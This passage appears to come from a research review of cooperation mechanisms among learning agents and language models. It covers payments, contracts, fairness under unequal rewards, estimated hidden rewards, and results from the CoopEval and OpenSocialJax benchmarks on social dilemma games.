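Another difficulty with payments is that no agent learns during the test, so paying a partner will not change its behaviour unless it can observe the payment and has already learned to respond to it. Contracts may work better because MOCA agents have practised under many different ones, so a stranger with the same training could respond to a new contract immediately.

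Leibo and colleagues trained each agent in some groups to maximise the group's average return. This imposed reward sharing was the closest they came to testing payments that agents choose to make. In Stag Hunt and another coordination game, sharing made little difference to the training scores of two of their three algorithms, but it brought their test scores closer to those of random play. The agents had learned only to cooperate, and unfamiliar defectors exploited them. In Cleanup, only the groups that shared rewards learned to play significantly better than random. Their agents cleaned the river but did not learn when to stop cleaning for a partner that gave nothing back.

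Some payment experiments partly test how agents do with new partners. Ivanov and colleagues' payments still worked on newly trained agents, though those agents had time to learn. The LIO harvester did less well with unfamiliar partners, and late in training it paid a scripted partner even for shots that missed.

### Agents with unequal rewards

*Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) studied unequal agents in Coin and Harvest, without payments. In one version of Coin, the high-reward agent gets 1.5 for any coin and loses 3 when the other agent takes its coin. The low-reward agent gets 0.5 and loses 1.

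These numbers determine whether an agent could profitably pay the other to leave a coin alone. The coin's owner would pay at most the penalty it avoids plus the value it gets from collecting the coin. The other agent would accept no less than the coin is worth to it.

| Owner of the coin | Least the other agent would accept | Most the owner would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Either agent in ordinary Coin | 1 | 3 |
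| High-reward agent | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Low-reward agent | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If agents paid for each coin separately, only the high-reward agent's coins would be protected, because it can easily pay the other agent to leave them alone, while the low-reward agent gains nothing by paying. Both would still benefit from an agreement to leave each other's coins alone, since selfish learners took every coin they could and averaged returns of about zero.

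Demir and colleagues tested two methods that give agents a built-in concern for fairness. In their version of Harvest, five agents received a reward of 1.5 per apple and five received 0.5. Under inequity aversion, the penalty for falling behind was so large that the low-reward agents stopped moving, and the others took the remaining apples. The second method penalises an agent when the balance between its own reward and the others' average departs from a target. Low-reward agents then aimed the time-out beam at high-reward ones, because that narrowed the gap. Agents of both kinds cooperated more when the researchers measured each agent's recent reward against the range that agent had itself experienced and made some smaller changes.

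Payment schemes that compare raw rewards would probably go wrong in a similar way. Under DRIVE, an agent that earns 1.5 per apple would tend to pay a neighbour that earns 0.5, even if both had shown the same restraint.

A payment for a specified action avoids this comparison and might even make inequality useful to the group. At the contract rate of 0.2 per piece of waste, an agent that gets 0.5 per apple has to clear 2.5 pieces to earn as much as it would from one apple, while an agent that gets 1.5 per apple has to clear 7.5. The agents that give up the least by cleaning would therefore have the most reason to clean.

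### Rewards that others cannot see

LIO, DRIVE and the coco value all require information about other agents' rewards. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, tested whether agents can cooperate without this information. Each agent learned a model that predicted its own reward from its observations and actions. It then applied this model to another agent's observations and actions to estimate what it would have earned in the other's place. The agents made no payments and were not purely selfish, since they had a built-in concern for others that used these estimates.

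In Escape Room with five agents, where three were needed at the lever, the best of these learners reached the maximum total of 17, while selfish learners got 0. In a five-agent Cleanup, agents that used estimated rewards produced about as much as agents that saw the true rewards. With inequity aversion they produced more, and the poorest agent earned over twice as much. Mohamed and colleagues explain that an agent that has just eaten appears much better off than one that is cleaning, although the cleaner will soon have apples too. Their best version also estimated these future rewards. True rewards were more useful than estimates in Harvest, where the estimates were least accurate.

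A payer could perhaps estimate a recipient's rewards in the same way. It would still need the recipient's observations and actions, which agents in this experiment could see during training. The estimate would also be wrong if the two agents valued the same things differently. When two of the five Cleanup agents valued an apple at 2 instead of 1, the group kept cooperating, but each agent still estimated the others' rewards using its own value for an apple. A payer that made this mistake could offer an agent that valued apples at 2 only half of what it gave up by cleaning.

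If an agent's costs are hidden, the power to veto a contract protects it from bad offers, but good deals may also fall through. Suppose a harvester gains 3 when a planter plants a bush, which costs the planter 1 with 60 percent probability and 2 otherwise. If the harvester offers 2, the planter always accepts and the harvester gains 1. If it offers 1, the planter accepts only 60 percent of the time, so the harvester gains 2 in those cases and 1.2 on average. A selfish harvester therefore offers 1, and 40 percent of the time the bush is not planted even though it would bring a gain of 3 at a cost of 2. The theorem that contracts always reach the best total assumes that the proposer knows what everyone will accept, so it does not cover this case.

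### Contracts between language models

Language models can read a contract's terms, so they can use one without first training together. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts with other ways of supporting cooperation among six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and tried every combination of models. The models played one-shot games, not gridworlds, and read all the rules and payoffs instead of learning by trial and error.

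Each player proposed a contract that attached a number of points to every action. A player that took an action received that many points from the others, or gave points to them if the number was negative. The players voted on the proposals, and the winning contract took effect only if everyone signed it.

One alternative was repetition, in which the same players met again and remembered the last three rounds. Another was reputation, in which players changed partners each round and saw each new partner's record. In one version, they also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners. The third was mediation, in which players could let a program with a published plan choose their actions.

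The table converts average payoffs to a scale where 0 percent means that everyone defects and 100 percent that everyone cooperates.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Reputation, longer record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
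| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the three-player public goods game, every act of cooperation adds the same amount to the total, and contracts only move points between players. The percentages for those two games are therefore also cooperation rates. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5, and the one with the lower number gains at the other's expense. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the proceeds. The total depends only on the investment, so 78 percent does not measure how often the second player shared.

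Most of the lead that contracts had over mediators came from the public goods game. The lead disappeared when Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which the models that earned more became more common. In that simulation, repetition, mediators and contracts all reached 99 percent or more, while the result without any mechanism fell to 2 percent. Contracts had done better in the original mix of models partly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to use the mediator.

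### Where the contracts failed

Some contracts did not pay enough for cooperation. In the trust game, the second player gets 20 by keeping the proceeds and 10 by sharing them, so a contract has to pay at least 10 more for sharing than for keeping. Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed a contract that made cooperation stable in this game 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 67 percent for the other models. Players also had more trouble agreeing on a contract in the trust game than in the other three games, where at least one proposal won everyone's vote 70 to 90 percent of the time.

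Signing a contract could also leave a player worse off. In the public goods game, a player can guarantee itself 1 point by refusing to sign and then defecting, but this option protects it only if it can tell when the terms are bad. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 that each player gets from full cooperation. Both averages varied widely over three repetitions. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

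Contracts were also the only mechanism that failed to get GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B to cooperate reliably in Stag Hunt, which the researchers ran as an extra check. They suspect that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models, especially in harder games. In theory, even capable players can get stuck in an equilibrium where everyone rejects every contract and defects.

### Language models in gridworlds with hidden rules

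*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in altered versions of Cleanup and Harvest. Five agents played five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map. They read the basic rules but had to discover others by experiment, and they kept notes from one trial to the next. They could not pay or message each other, so the results don't concern payments, but they do show which agents a payment scheme would have to reward.

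In the Cleanup version, agents made cleaning tools by picking up two basic tools in the right order. Dark waste had to become medium and then light before an agent could clear it. In nearly all single-model teams, fewer agents cleaned as the trials went on. One GPT-6-Sol agent ate 15 apples in its second trial without clearing any waste. It noted that three others were each handling one stage of the cleaning, and planned to keep harvesting while they worked.

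When five different models played together, Claude Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the cleaning, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. But Claude earned far less than in a team of its own copies, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. Those models could have paid Claude out of the extra apples.

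Every team in the Harvest version ate its last apple before the trial ended. All-Claude teams made the apples last much longer than the other teams did, but Claude stopped holding back in the mixed team, noting that "apples held back mostly go to others". The comparisons between models are rough because each uses only three sets of hidden rules per game.

Christoffersen and colleagues' contract for Cleanup would not fit the new version well, because it pays for each piece of waste an agent clears. Of the three GPT-6-Sol cleaners, only the one that finished the job would earn anything. The contract could instead pay for every change of shade, which the environment can detect. It would still pay nothing for the time an agent spends finding out which tools work, even though 9 of the 16 possible combinations do nothing and other agents could learn by watching its successes.
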